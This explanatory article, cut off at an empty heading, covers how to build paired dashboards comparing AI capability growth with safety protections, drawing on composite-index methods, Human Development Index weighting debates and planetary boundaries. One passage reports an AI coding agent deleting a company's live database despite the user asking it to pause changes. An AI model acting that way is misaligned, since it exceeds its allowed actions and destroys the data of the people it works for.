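# Paired indicator dashboards for AI capability growth and societal safety margins

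## What paired indicators measure and how an index is built

An indicator is a measured quantity that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Exam results, for example, stand in for what pupils have learned, and life expectancy for the health of a population. A dashboard shows several indicators side by side, while a composite index merges them into a single number, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does. Statistical agencies have built both for decades, mostly to compare countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a widely followed guide to building composite indices.

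A paired indicator dashboard for artificial intelligence (AI) shows each measure of growth in AI capability or use beside a measure of the protection or harm associated with the same risk. Readers can use each pair to judge the safety margin, which is how far existing protection exceeds or falls short of what current capability and use require.

A capability curve alone cannot show how safe people are. Suppose AI systems can find 1,000 software flaws a month, up from 100 a year earlier. If software maintainers used to repair 50 flaws a month and now repair 1,200 with the same AI tools, computer users are probably safer than they were. If maintainers still repair 50, users are in serious trouble, even though the capability curve is the same. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026)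 similarly advise policymakers to judge a new capability by whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, or weakens existing safeguards in biosecurity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, gave one company that tracked its risks through capability levels only 50 per cent for risk monitoring and told it to watch other risk indicators as well.

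### Capability, deployment, protection and harm

Capability is what an AI system can do in tests. One common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Deployment is how many people and organisations use AI, what they use it for, and how much power it has to act on real systems. Protection covers oversight of AI systems and society's preparedness. Harm is the damage that actually occurs.

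The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews AI capabilities, applications and risks, then assesses the governance readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators. It treats capability and deployment separately, which is useful because they affect risk in different ways. Greater capability makes some harmful activities cheaper and easier to carry out at scale. For example, criminals have used synthetic voices to pose as technical support staff and persuade people to pay fees or install malware. Deeper deployment changes where a fault does damage. In July 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes, which an equally capable model without access to the database could not have done.

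Capability and deployment also follow different timelines. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, so the exact 69-year gap is unreliable, but the respondents clearly did not expect deployment to follow capability immediately.

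The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) divides protection, the societal side of the pair, into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For a chemical or biological attack, one possible measure of coping capacity is the size of a country's stockpile of medical countermeasures.

Workplace safety has established terms for distinguishing measures that give early warning from those that don't. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), published by the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, defines leading indicators as preventive and predictive measures of events that come before an injury, and lagging indicators as counts of what has already happened. The time a firm takes to respond to a hazard report is a leading indicator, while its injury rate is a lagging one. OSHA recommends using both. In one of its examples, a car plant finds that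 22 workers were hurt in trips and falls in a year, so it starts to track daily clearing of the assembly floor. In one scenario, workers clear the floor every day but people keep falling, because the cleaning happens in the afternoon and the floor is cluttered again by the next morning. The leading indicator is perfect, so the plant can detect the problem only from its injury count. The OECD's guidance on chemical accidents makes a similar distinction between activity indicators and outcome indicators, and applies it to prevention, preparedness and response.

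In AI, capability usually leads deployment, and deployment leads harm. Protection also leads harm, in OSHA's sense, but it tends to trail capability because people mostly build defences after they have seen what they must defend against. An indicator is therefore leading only in relation to another series of numbers, and a dashboard should state which series each indicator is supposed to lead.

Counting harms works tolerably well for frequent, limited damage such as fraud, where last month's cases can improve next month's defences, but poorly for rare and irreversible damage. For the latter, the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Counts also depend on someone reporting the event, and fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries the conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

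### Three ways to express a margin

One invented pair can illustrate all three. In this example, auditors have shown that their checks catch serious errors in AI work on tasks of up to 96 hours, and the AI agents in use can complete 24-hour tasks.

Expressed as a difference, the margin is 96 − 24 = 72 hours. Subtraction works here because both indicators are measured in hours, but most pairs have no common unit. For example, one indicator might count cyberattacks and the other trained inspectors. A builder can put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the scores, but then the size of the margin, and even its sign, depends on how the builder chose the scales.

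As a ratio, the margin is 96 / 24 = 4. A ratio needs a true zero, where there is none of the thing being measured. Task length has a true zero, but temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit does not. An OECD handbook illustrates the problem with an index that combines temperature and humidity for two imaginary countries, dividing each figure by that of the leading country. One country's index rises very slightly from 2003 to 2004 when temperatures are in Celsius, but falls when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. A capability index has the same defect if its makers picked the zero point for convenience, so a claim that one model is "20 per cent more capable" on such an index is meaningless. Unlike a difference, a ratio can combine different units, such as human reviewers per thousand AI agents, but then no particular value marks the point where protection is enough.

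As a length of time, the margin is how long protection will remain sufficient. If the agents' task length doubles every 4 months and the checks do not improve, two doublings use up the margin in 8 months. If the reach of the checks also doubles, every 12 months, the margin lasts 12 months. In general

$$t = \frac{\log_2(P/R)}{1/d_R - 1/d_P}$$

where *P* is what protection can handle, *R* is what present capability requires, and *d* with the matching letter is the doubling time of each. The formula holds only while the requirement grows faster than the protection. Time is the form that planners can use most directly, since they can compare it with how long new protection takes to build: a better check that needs 18 months of development arrives too late in either case. The price is a forecast, with all its errors. The OECD describes a relative of this measure, "time distance", that can rest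 on past data alone. Women's life expectancy reached 75 years in Sweden in about 1960 and in the United Kingdom in 1970, so the distance between the countries is ten years.

The difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions. If the agents advance from 24 to 96 hours while the checks advance from 96 to 240, the difference doubles from 72 hours to 144, but the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5.

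### The ten steps of the handbook

The OECD wrote its ten steps for indices that rank countries, but most of them apply equally to a dashboard that keeps its indicators separate. The first step is to write a theoretical framework that defines what the builders want to measure, what its parts are, and the rule for including an indicator. A common mistake at this step is to mix inputs with outputs, as an innovation index does when it adds research spending to the number of new products. An AI index that added safety budgets to harms prevented would make the same mistake.

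The second step is to select the data. Builders judge each candidate indicator on its relevance, soundness and timeliness. When the right figure does not exist, they accept a proxy, such as the number of employees with access to a computer instead of the number who use one.

The third step in building an index is to deal with missing data, either by dropping incomplete cases or by estimating the missing values. Estimates are most dangerous when a value is missing because of how high or low it is. Households with high incomes, for example, are less likely to report them, and no statistical test can confirm that data are missing for this reason. An AI company with an embarrassing safety record has a similar motive not to report it, so its competitors' average is a doubtful substitute for its own figure.

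The fourth step is multivariate analysis, in which builders examine how the indicators move together to find out whether several of them measure the same thing. The OECD advises against this when there are few cases relative to the number of indicators. That condition is hard to meet for AI because only a handful of companies work at the frontier.

The fifth step, normalisation, puts indicators with different units on a common scale. Two methods dominate. Min-max normalisation places a value *x* between a lowest and a highest point, and z-score normalisation counts how many standard deviations *σ* (the usual measure of spread) it lies from the mean *x̄*:

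$$I = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma}$$

The handbook's data on average years of schooling in 23 countries run from 7.1 to 12, with a mean of about 9.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.58. Finland, at 10 years, gets a min-max score of (10 − 7.1) / (12 − 7.1) = 0.59 and a z-score of 0.26. The min-max score depends heavily on the end points. The first row of the table below uses the handbook's data, and the other rows change only the end points.

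| End points (years of schooling) | Finland (10) | United States (12) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 and 12, the lowest and highest in the data | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 3 and 12, after a country with 3 years joins | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 7.1 and 14, after a country with 14 years joins | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0 and 15, fixed in advance | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The schooling figures for Finland and the United States are the same in every row, but the same two-year gap counts for three times as much in the first row as in the last. The choice of end points therefore acts as a hidden weight.

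End points matter even more when a dashboard follows change over time. If every country gains one year of schooling, all the z-scores stay the same, and so do min-max scores that take their end points from the current data. A table of AI companies built this way would show no change if oversight worsened by the same amount at every company. Mazziotta (2024), in *The perfect composite index does not exist*, recommends fixed "goalposts" for comparisons over time, chosen to span each indicator's range over the whole period. Fast growth can push an indicator past its goalposts. If a scale runs from 0 to 1 and 24-hour tasks define the top, agents that reach 96 hours score 4. Raising the top to 96 hours would cut the old score of 1 to 0.25. Taking logarithms first makes each doubling an equal step, which keeps the chart readable but assumes that going from 24 to 48 hours matters as much as going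 from 1 to 2.

Builders must also decide each indicator's polarity, which is whether a higher value raises or lowers the index. Mazziotta points out that national income has positive polarity in an index of development and negative polarity in an index of poverty. Similarly, greater AI capability raises an index of technical progress but, other things equal, lowers an index of safety margins.

The sixth step is weighting and aggregation. A weight sets how much an indicator counts, and the aggregation rule (an arithmetic mean, for example) combines the weighted indicators. The OECD calls weights, including equal weights, "essentially value judgements". The seventh step is uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, in which builders recalculate the index with other plausible weights, scales and aggregation rules and publish the range of results.

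In the eighth step, builders go back to the data to see what produced the total. On the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure that the handbook uses as its running example, Finland scores 74 out of 100 overall but 19 on patents, a gap the overall score doesn't show. In the ninth step, builders compare the index with other measures, such as national income, after removing any component that appears in both. The tenth step is presentation. The European Commission's *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (2005) warns that different displays of the same information can change the policy message.

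### What the steps leave open

A builder who follows all ten steps carefully must still make decisions that no formula settles. These include which indicators to pair, and an OECD review of measures beyond GDP recommends a dashboard small enough to grasp but large enough to cover what people care about most. The builder must also decide whether to keep the indicators separate or merge them into an index and, if they are merged, how much weight to give each one. Thresholds, the values at which an indicator's reading changes class or an action is due, must be chosen too.

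Finally, an index's designers must decide what happens when an indicator crosses its threshold. Sarma and colleagues want concrete, observable triggers, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They argue that either event should make planners revise any assumption that advanced AI is still a long way off.

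## The Human Development Index and the dispute over weights and averages

The Human Development Index (HDI) is probably the best-known composite index, and economists have argued about its weights and its method of averaging for most of its history. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by national income alone. It combines health, education and income, which have no common unit and don't always improve together. Merging AI capability and protection into one number poses the same difficulty.

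### How UNDP calculates the index

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current method. Each indicator gets a score from 0 to 1 based on where it falls between two fixed goalposts: 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, 0 and 18 years for the schooling a child can expect, 0 and 15 years for the schooling adults have had, and $100 and $75,000 for national income per head. UNDP takes the logarithm of income first, because an extra dollar probably widens people's opportunities less when their income is already high. Income above $75,000 does not raise the score further.

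Benin, for example, had a life expectancy of 60.8 years in 2023, which gives a health score of 0.628. Its two schooling scores, 0.578 for children and 0.213 for adults, average 0.396. Its income of $3,806 per head scores 0.550. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product:

$$(0.628 \times 0.396 \times 0.550)^{1/3} = 0.515$$

Until 2010 UNDP used the arithmetic mean, which would give Benin 0.525. UNDP changed the rule because the arithmetic mean treats the three scores as perfect substitutes, so a country can make up for any loss in its health score with an equal gain in its income score. Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the UNDP office that compiles the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the geometric mean, the lower a country's score in one area, the more an improvement in that area raises its index.

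### How far one score can offset another

Suppose a country scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income. The table shows its index under three aggregation rules, and how the index changes if one score rises by 0.1.

| Rule | Index now | If income rises to 0.4 | If health rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
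| Lowest value | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation. It gives this country the same index as one that scores 0.7 on everything, and a government gains as much from raising its best score as from raising its worst by the same amount. The geometric mean allows partial compensation. If one score halves, another must double to keep the index where it was, and a score of zero makes the index zero. Using the lowest value allows no compensation, but then only the weakest score affects the index. Health in this country could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and the index would stay at 0.30.

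These differences are large only when scores are uneven, which is why Benin's two averages are so close. UNDP also doesn't use the same average throughout. Within education it now uses the arithmetic mean, so children's expected schooling can fully offset adults' lack of schooling. UNDP considers this right because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to enrol all their children.

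### The price of a year of life

Any index that lets income offset health puts a price on health. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011), then the World Bank's director of research, calculated that price for the 2010 version of the HDI. He defined it as the extra income per head that would keep a country's HDI constant if its life expectancy fell by one year.

In the index, an extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a head and shortened the average life by a year would therefore have counted as human development. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. The geometric mean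 had lowered the value in all but eight of the 169 countries.

The formula shows why. With education unchanged, the HDI stays constant when the income score rises by the same proportion as the health score falls. For small changes under the current goalposts, the price of a year is

$$\text{price} = \frac{y \,\ln(y/100)}{L - 20}$$

where *y* is income per head and *L* is life expectancy. For Benin this comes to about $340, compared with $388 under an arithmetic mean. As income approaches its $100 floor, however, the logarithm approaches zero and so does the price. Zimbabwe's income was only just above the floor that UNDP used in 2010. Its income score was therefore close to zero, and a few cents raised that score by a large proportion. UNDP had adopted the geometric mean to stop countries from trading away their weakest dimension. In Zimbabwe the weakest dimension was income, so the new rule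 made years of life very cheap.

By contrast, the new index overvalued schooling. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that it valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return.

Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than welfare or what a society cares about, so these figures are not values. In his view, the large differences among them show only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. He also thought the change of formula had little practical effect, since it moved Africa's average HDI from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world average.

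Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that UNDP could hardly call trade-offs irrelevant after changing the formula to improve them. He seems to be right. Rodríguez's argument explains why the index puts a high dollar value on a year of life in Qatar, but not why it values one at 51 cents in Zimbabwe. Even a pure measure of capabilities should not treat 51 cents and a year of life as equal.

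Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI with an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which generalises the old HDI and limits substitution more gently. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. The article traces each fault to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without them. Anyone building an index therefore has to check both its rankings and its trade-offs, since a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

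### Why a weight is not an influence

The HDI gives its three dimensions equal weight, but equal weights often do not give dimensions equal influence on the result, as most readers would assume. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates this with a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, each weighted one third.

Suppose the three scores are unrelated, but publications vary much more between people, with a variance of 7, compared with 1 for each of the others. Publications then account for 78 per cent of the variation in the total, and teaching for under 2 per cent. The dean can fix this by rescaling the scores to equal variance. But if the teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7, each will then have almost three times the influence of publications, because the total counts what they share twice.

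To measure influence, Paruolo and colleagues use the correlation ratio

$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E(y \mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)}$$

where *y* is the index, *x<sub>i</sub>* is one indicator, *E* is an expected value and *V* is a variance. It gives the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that indicator were the same for everyone. They applied it to the 2009 HDI, which still had four indicators with unequal weights.

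| Indicator in the 2009 HDI | Weight | Influence (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Income per head | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| School enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The influences add up to more than 1 because the indicators overlap. Enrolment had about the same influence as life expectancy, with a third of the weight. Correlations between the indicators ran from 0.70 to 0.81, so they all ranked countries in much the same order, and the weights were, in the paper's words, "little more than cosmetic". In the 2010 HDI, the three dimensions have equal weights and nearly equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues found the same balance when they recalculated the index with an arithmetic mean, so the geometric mean does not explain it.

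Changing the weights often can't repair a mismatch between a component's intended and actual influence. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) examined the Resource Governance Index, which grades how openly countries run their oil, gas and mining industries. The index's makers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. Reporting should therefore have had 40 per cent of the total influence, but it had 30. To reach 40, the makers would have needed a weight of 1.30 for reporting and −0.46 for safeguards, so a country would have lost points for having better safeguards.

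Negative correlations between components distort an index even more. The Good Country Index weights its seven components equally, so each should have 14 per cent of the influence. International peace and security had less than 2 per cent, because countries that did well on it tended to do badly on the other six. A reader who cares about peace would learn almost nothing about it from the total. Becker and colleagues regard negative correlation as a sign of a conceptual problem. They cite an earlier review of the Sustainable Society Index, which had the same problem. The review concluded that such indicators should be shown on a scoreboard rather than merged.

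### Who should set the weights

If every indicator in an index has the same weight, whoever chooses the indicators also decides how much each topic counts. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* gives 166 indicators equal weight, and 57 of them concern the environment, so the environment makes up 34 per cent of the total weight. In AI, capability tests are far easier to find than measures of protection. If an index gave equal weight to 20 capability tests and 5 measures of protection, capability would make up 80 per cent of the total.

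Under expert allocation, a panel divides a budget of, say, 100 points between the indicators. This at least makes someone responsible for the judgement. But panellists give points for importance, while a weight in an averaged index sets how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, use a sustainability index in which 100 million euros of national income make up for a loss of one percentage point in protected species. If the builder switches to income per head, the weight on income has to change to keep the same trade-off, even though nobody's view of the importance of wildlife has changed.

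Munda and Nardo accept only one method of setting weights for an averaged index. The builder shows experts two countries that differ on two indicators, and the experts adjust one score until they judge the countries equally good. Few builders attempt this method, which requires nine such judgements for ten indicators and fails if the data are uncertain.

Principal component analysis derives the weights from the data by finding the combination of indicators that varies most between countries. No panel can bias them, but they don't reflect how much each indicator matters. An indicator that moves independently of the rest gets little weight, even if it is the only one that tracks a fatal risk. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are hard to explain, and that the makers of one well-known index of market regulation replaced them with a simpler scheme.

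The last option is to let the weights differ from case to case. Data envelopment analysis gives each country or town the weights that produce its best score, so that none can blame a poor result on the weighting. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* applies a version with limits on the weights to 393 towns. Without limits, the method could put nearly all the weight on a town's one strong point, and it could do the same for an AI company with excellent security and no incident reporting. The OECD's Better Life Index instead asks members of the public to rate the importance of each dimension of life. This makes clear whose values the weights reflect, but it produces a separate index for each user.

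### Rankings that ignore the size of a lead

Munda and Nardo argue that builders who insist that weights should express importance must replace averages with a non-compensatory rule, in which a high score on one indicator cannot make up for a low score on another. They recommend Condorcet voting rules, which compare countries two at a time. The country that does better on an indicator gets votes equal to that indicator's weight, and the country with more votes ranks higher. The indicators' units don't affect the ranking, because the rule uses only the order of the scores.

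Munda and Nardo acknowledge that a non-compensatory rule may lose information about intensity. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would beat a country with 0.89, 0.89 and 0.88, because it scores higher on two of the three indicators. The rule therefore does not guarantee that a disastrous score will count heavily, and a builder who wants that guarantee needs to use the lowest value.

Majority comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose country A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 for health, education and income, B scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, and C scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one, so the builder needs another rule to rank them. The result is still only a ranking, which, like a z-score, can't show a decline that every country shares.

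### The case for one number and the case against it

Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, attribute the index's popularity to its simplicity. For example, the latest edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), found that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress on record outside the pandemic years, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. At this pace, the world will reach UNDP's threshold for very high human development in around 2060 instead of 2030. A newspaper can print that in two lines, but not a table of four indicators for nearly 200 countries.

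A single number also allows comparison, which makes accountability possible. Becker and colleagues argue that rankings make governments and institutions question their own standards. A government that can choose among twenty indicators will quote the flattering ones, but selective quoting is harder with a single total that someone else has calculated.

The main objection is that a total can lead people to pursue the wrong goal. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) warn of misleading policy messages from poorly built or misread indices, and Paruolo and colleagues imagine a policymaker who merges universities because a popular league table rewards size. Totals also hide differences. In 2026 UNDP introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories. Countries with low human development scored 0.62 and those with very high human development scored 0.61, although the two groups have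 different strengths.

The best-known argument against merging indicators into one number comes from the 2009 report of the commission on measuring economic performance and social progress, led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. The commission pointed out that a gauge that added a car's speed to its remaining fuel would not help the driver, who needs the two figures separately because one calls for braking and the other for refuelling. The commission also objected that index makers publish their weights, but that "their normative implications are seldom made explicit or justified". Ravallion's 51 cents is an example, since UNDP had never published the prices implied by its index.

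As a compromise, Luzzati and Gucciardi, in *A non-simplistic approach to composite indicators and rankings*, calculate many composites with different scales, weights and aggregation rules, and derive the ranking from the whole set. This protects readers from one builder's arbitrary choices, but each composite still combines separate measures into one number, so readers cannot tell when one of those measures requires action.

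The two sides partly have different users in mind. The HDI's readers mostly want to know which countries are ahead and whether the world is improving, and a rough total serves them fairly well. People who must decide what to do next need to see the separate components.

### Capability and protection in one index

A paired dashboard for AI is mainly for people who must decide what to do next. Restricting a model's release and hiring more inspectors are different decisions, usually made by different people, who can't tell from a merged score which is needed.

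The arithmetic is also unfavourable. Suppose a builder scores capability *C* and protection *P* from 0 to 1 and averages them. If capability moves from 0.6 to 0.9 while protection falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the average stays at 0.6, because the index has treated greater capability as compensation for lost protection. The builder can reverse the capability score, so that more capability lowers the index. But the average of 1 − *C* and *P* is

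$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(P - C)$$

which is simply the difference between protection and capability on another scale. The reader has gained nothing over the plain difference and can no longer see which side moved. Unequal weights would add a hidden exchange rate between the two.

A geometric mean makes the trade-off between capability and protection more extreme near the end of the scale, for the same reason as in Zimbabwe. If capability rises from 0.98 to 0.99, its reversed score halves from 0.02 to 0.01, and protection would have to double to keep the index constant. The builder's choice of top goalpost mostly determines whether a model scores 0.98 or 0.90.

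Capability and protection also tend to grow together, as companies and governments respond to stronger models. After the reversal, one score falls while the other rises. Becker and colleagues treat this kind of negative correlation as a warning against merging scores.

Merging across different risks is more dangerous than merging within a pair. Averaging all pairs would let a large vaccine stockpile offset unrepaired software, although vaccines do nothing for a hospital whose computers are down. If a dashboard must have a headline figure, the lowest margin among the pairs is the safest choice, provided that the builder names the pair it came from and shows the others beside it. A single bad measurement can set that figure, so the builder should check the lowest pair most carefully before publishing.

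## Planetary boundaries and their adaptation to AI

The planetary boundaries framework is a dashboard of nine environmental processes, such as climate change and freshwater use, with a separate limit for each. Earth system scientists proposed it in 2009. They do not combine the nine measures into an index, so a healthy ozone layer cannot offset the loss of forests. Because there are no weights to dispute, critics have questioned the evidence for the limits and who has the right to set them. In 2026 two groups of finance researchers adapted the idea to AI under the name Silicon Boundaries, and most of the old disputes apply to their version too.

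### How scientists set a boundary

In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) used the Holocene, the period of stable climate since the last ice age, as their reference. People developed farming and complex societies during those roughly 10,000 years, and nobody knows whether such societies can thrive on a very different planet. The scientists therefore asked how far people can change the Earth without a serious risk of pushing it out of Holocene conditions.

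The planetary boundaries framework covers nine processes that regulate the planet as a whole. Each has an indicator, called a control variable, chosen to apply wherever the process operates, track it robustly and have reliable data. The choice was otherwise pragmatic, so some control variables measure damage, such as the rate at which species die out, while others measure the human pressure that causes damage, such as the flow of phosphorus into the sea.

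For each variable, they then estimated a zone of uncertainty, the range of values within which a dangerous change may begin, given what scientists know. They placed the boundary at the safe end of that zone. The "safe operating space" is the region inside all nine boundaries.

The table gives the 2009 boundaries, several of which scientists have since revised. The last column follows the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), an annual assessment that uses the current versions.

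| Process | Control variable in 2009 | Boundary (zone of uncertainty) | Crossed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm (350–550) | Yes |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of aragonite, a shell mineral, relative to pre-industrial level | 80% (80–70%) | Yes |
| Ozone depletion | Loss of stratospheric ozone | 5% (5–10%) | No |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | Nitrogen taken from the air, relative to natural fixation on land | 25% (25–35%) | Yes |
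| Freshwater use | Water consumed from rivers, lakes and aquifers | 4,000 km³ a year (4,000–6,000) | Yes |
| Land use | Share of ice-free land under crops | 15% (15–20%) | Yes |
| Biodiversity loss | Extinctions per million species a year | 10 (10–100) | Yes |
| Aerosols (airborne particles) | Particle concentration, by region | None set | No |
| Chemical pollution | Several candidates | None set | Yes |

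Rockström and colleagues left two rows without a number because they could not justify one. For chemical pollution, for instance, toxicologists had data on only a few thousand of the 80,000 to 100,000 chemicals on the market. For every process, they also rated how well they understood it, whether it was likely to have a threshold and how sure they were of the boundary's position. An AI dashboard could do both. Readers would see from an empty row that a risk exists but nobody can measure it yet, and the ratings would keep them from trusting every number equally.

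### Carbon dioxide at 350 and 450 parts per million

The boundary for carbon dioxide is based mainly on evidence from ancient climates. It suggests that, over the past 65 million years, the planet was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. If large ice sheets formed between 550 and 350 ppm as the concentration fell, some of them may disappear in the same range as it rises. The comparison is imperfect because an existing ice sheet can survive conditions in which a new one would not form. Rockström and colleagues still made 350 to 550 ppm the zone of uncertainty and set the boundary at 350 ppm, which the 2009 concentration of 387 ppm already exceeded.

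They also considered climate sensitivity *S*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Starting from the pre-industrial 280 ppm, a concentration *C* leads to a warming of roughly

$$\Delta T = S \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{280}\right)$$

Climate models that include only fast feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and sea ice, give an *S* of about 3°C. The formula then gives 1°C of warming at 350 ppm and 2°C at 450 ppm. Slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets, may raise *S* to about 6°C, which would double both figures. Rockström and colleagues concluded that the models might seriously understate long-term warming, which was another reason to stay at the low end of the range.

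In *Planetary boundaries*, Steffen, Richardson and colleagues (2015) kept the boundary at 350 ppm but lowered the top of the zone of uncertainty from 550 to 450 ppm. They pointed to changes that had already occurred at about 400 ppm, including more intense heat waves and faster loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. In *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) kept both numbers but renamed the zone the "zone of increasing risk", explaining that they had based it on more than scientific uncertainty.

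Moving the top of the zone changed how bad any given reading looks. The next table shows how far the atmospheric concentration has moved through the zone, where 0 is the boundary and 1 is the start of high risk. The 2026 concentration comes from Globaïa's *7 of 9 Planetary Boundaries are breached* (2026), an interactive companion to the Potsdam assessment.

| Year | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Zone of 350–550 | Zone of 350–450 |
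|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 387 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 2014 | 398.5 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 2026 | 426 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The scores in the last column are twice as high for the same concentration. This is min-max normalisation again, and the choice of end points has the same hidden effect on the scores as it did for years of schooling. At the average rate of increase since 2014, about 2.3 ppm a year, the concentration will pass 450 ppm in about ten years.

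Climate change has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that human activity adds per square metre of the Earth. Its boundary is 1.0 watt, and its zone of increasing risk ends at 1.5. Globaïa puts the 2026 value at 3.1. Carbon dioxide is still inside its zone, but radiative forcing is far past the end of its own. Globaïa grades climate change as "high risk", in line with the worse of the two, and the framework has no rule for offsetting a worse reading with a better one.

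### What the count of crossed boundaries measures

News reports on planetary boundaries usually give only the number of boundaries crossed. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* traces that number's history up to 2025.

| Assessment | Boundaries crossed | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3 | Climate change, biodiversity loss, nitrogen |
| 2015 | 4 | Land use |
| 2023 | 6 | Freshwater, synthetic substances |
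| 2025 | 7 | Ocean acidification |
| 2026 | 7 | None |

Conditions can worsen even when the number of broken planetary boundaries stays the same. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), all seven were at their highest recorded levels of transgression in 2026.

The count of crossed boundaries can also rise because scientists have changed what they measure. In 2009 crops covered about 12 per cent of the land, below the limit of 15 per cent. Steffen and colleagues then replaced cropland with the share of original forest still standing, because forests have a stronger influence on climate. The new boundary was 75 per cent and only 62 per cent remained, so land use went from safe to crossed. They also loosened the nitrogen limit, from 35 million tonnes a year to 62 million, but actual use was about 150 million, so that boundary stayed crossed.

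The case of ocean acidification is less clear. In 2009 the scientists put the pre-industrial saturation of aragonite at 3.44 and the boundary at 80 per cent of that, or about 2.75. Globaïa's 2026 reading of 2.85 would still be inside that boundary. The ocean has become more acidic since 2009, but the seventh crossing also depends on a revised boundary.

Richardson and colleagues introduced a control variable for the living world, the amount of the planet's plant growth that people harvest or prevent, as a share of the Holocene average. They set the limit at 10 per cent, which people had exceeded by the late nineteenth century. They estimated the share at 30 per cent for 2020, but Globaïa shows 21 per cent for 2026. If the transgression is at a record high, the lower figure must come from a new estimation method. Dashboard builders who change a measure therefore have to recalculate its earlier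 values, or readers will mistake the new method for a change in the world.

### A threshold in nature and a limit people choose

A natural threshold exists whether or not anyone has found it. Aragonite, from which corals and many molluscs build their skeletons and shells, starts to dissolve when its saturation falls below 1. The ozone hole over Antarctica, which surprised scientists, resulted from crossing another threshold.

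A planetary boundary, by contrast, is a limit that people choose. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary for aragonite saturation at 2.75 rather than just above 1, because corals suffer long before their skeletons dissolve and because polar waters will reach 1 while the global average is still well above it. They called the value subjective and held that the position of any boundary depends on how much risk people are willing to take and how well their societies could cope with the consequences.

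The distance between boundary and threshold also gives people time to react. Steffen and colleagues illustrate this with haze over South Asia, which can weaken the monsoon. On a scale of how much light the particles block, the natural background is about 0.15, and the monsoon is likely to weaken substantially at around 0.50. They set the boundary at 0.25. They note that some systems give early signs of an approaching threshold, such as slower recovery from disturbances, but these signs help only if people still have time to change course.

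### Boundaries without a tipping point

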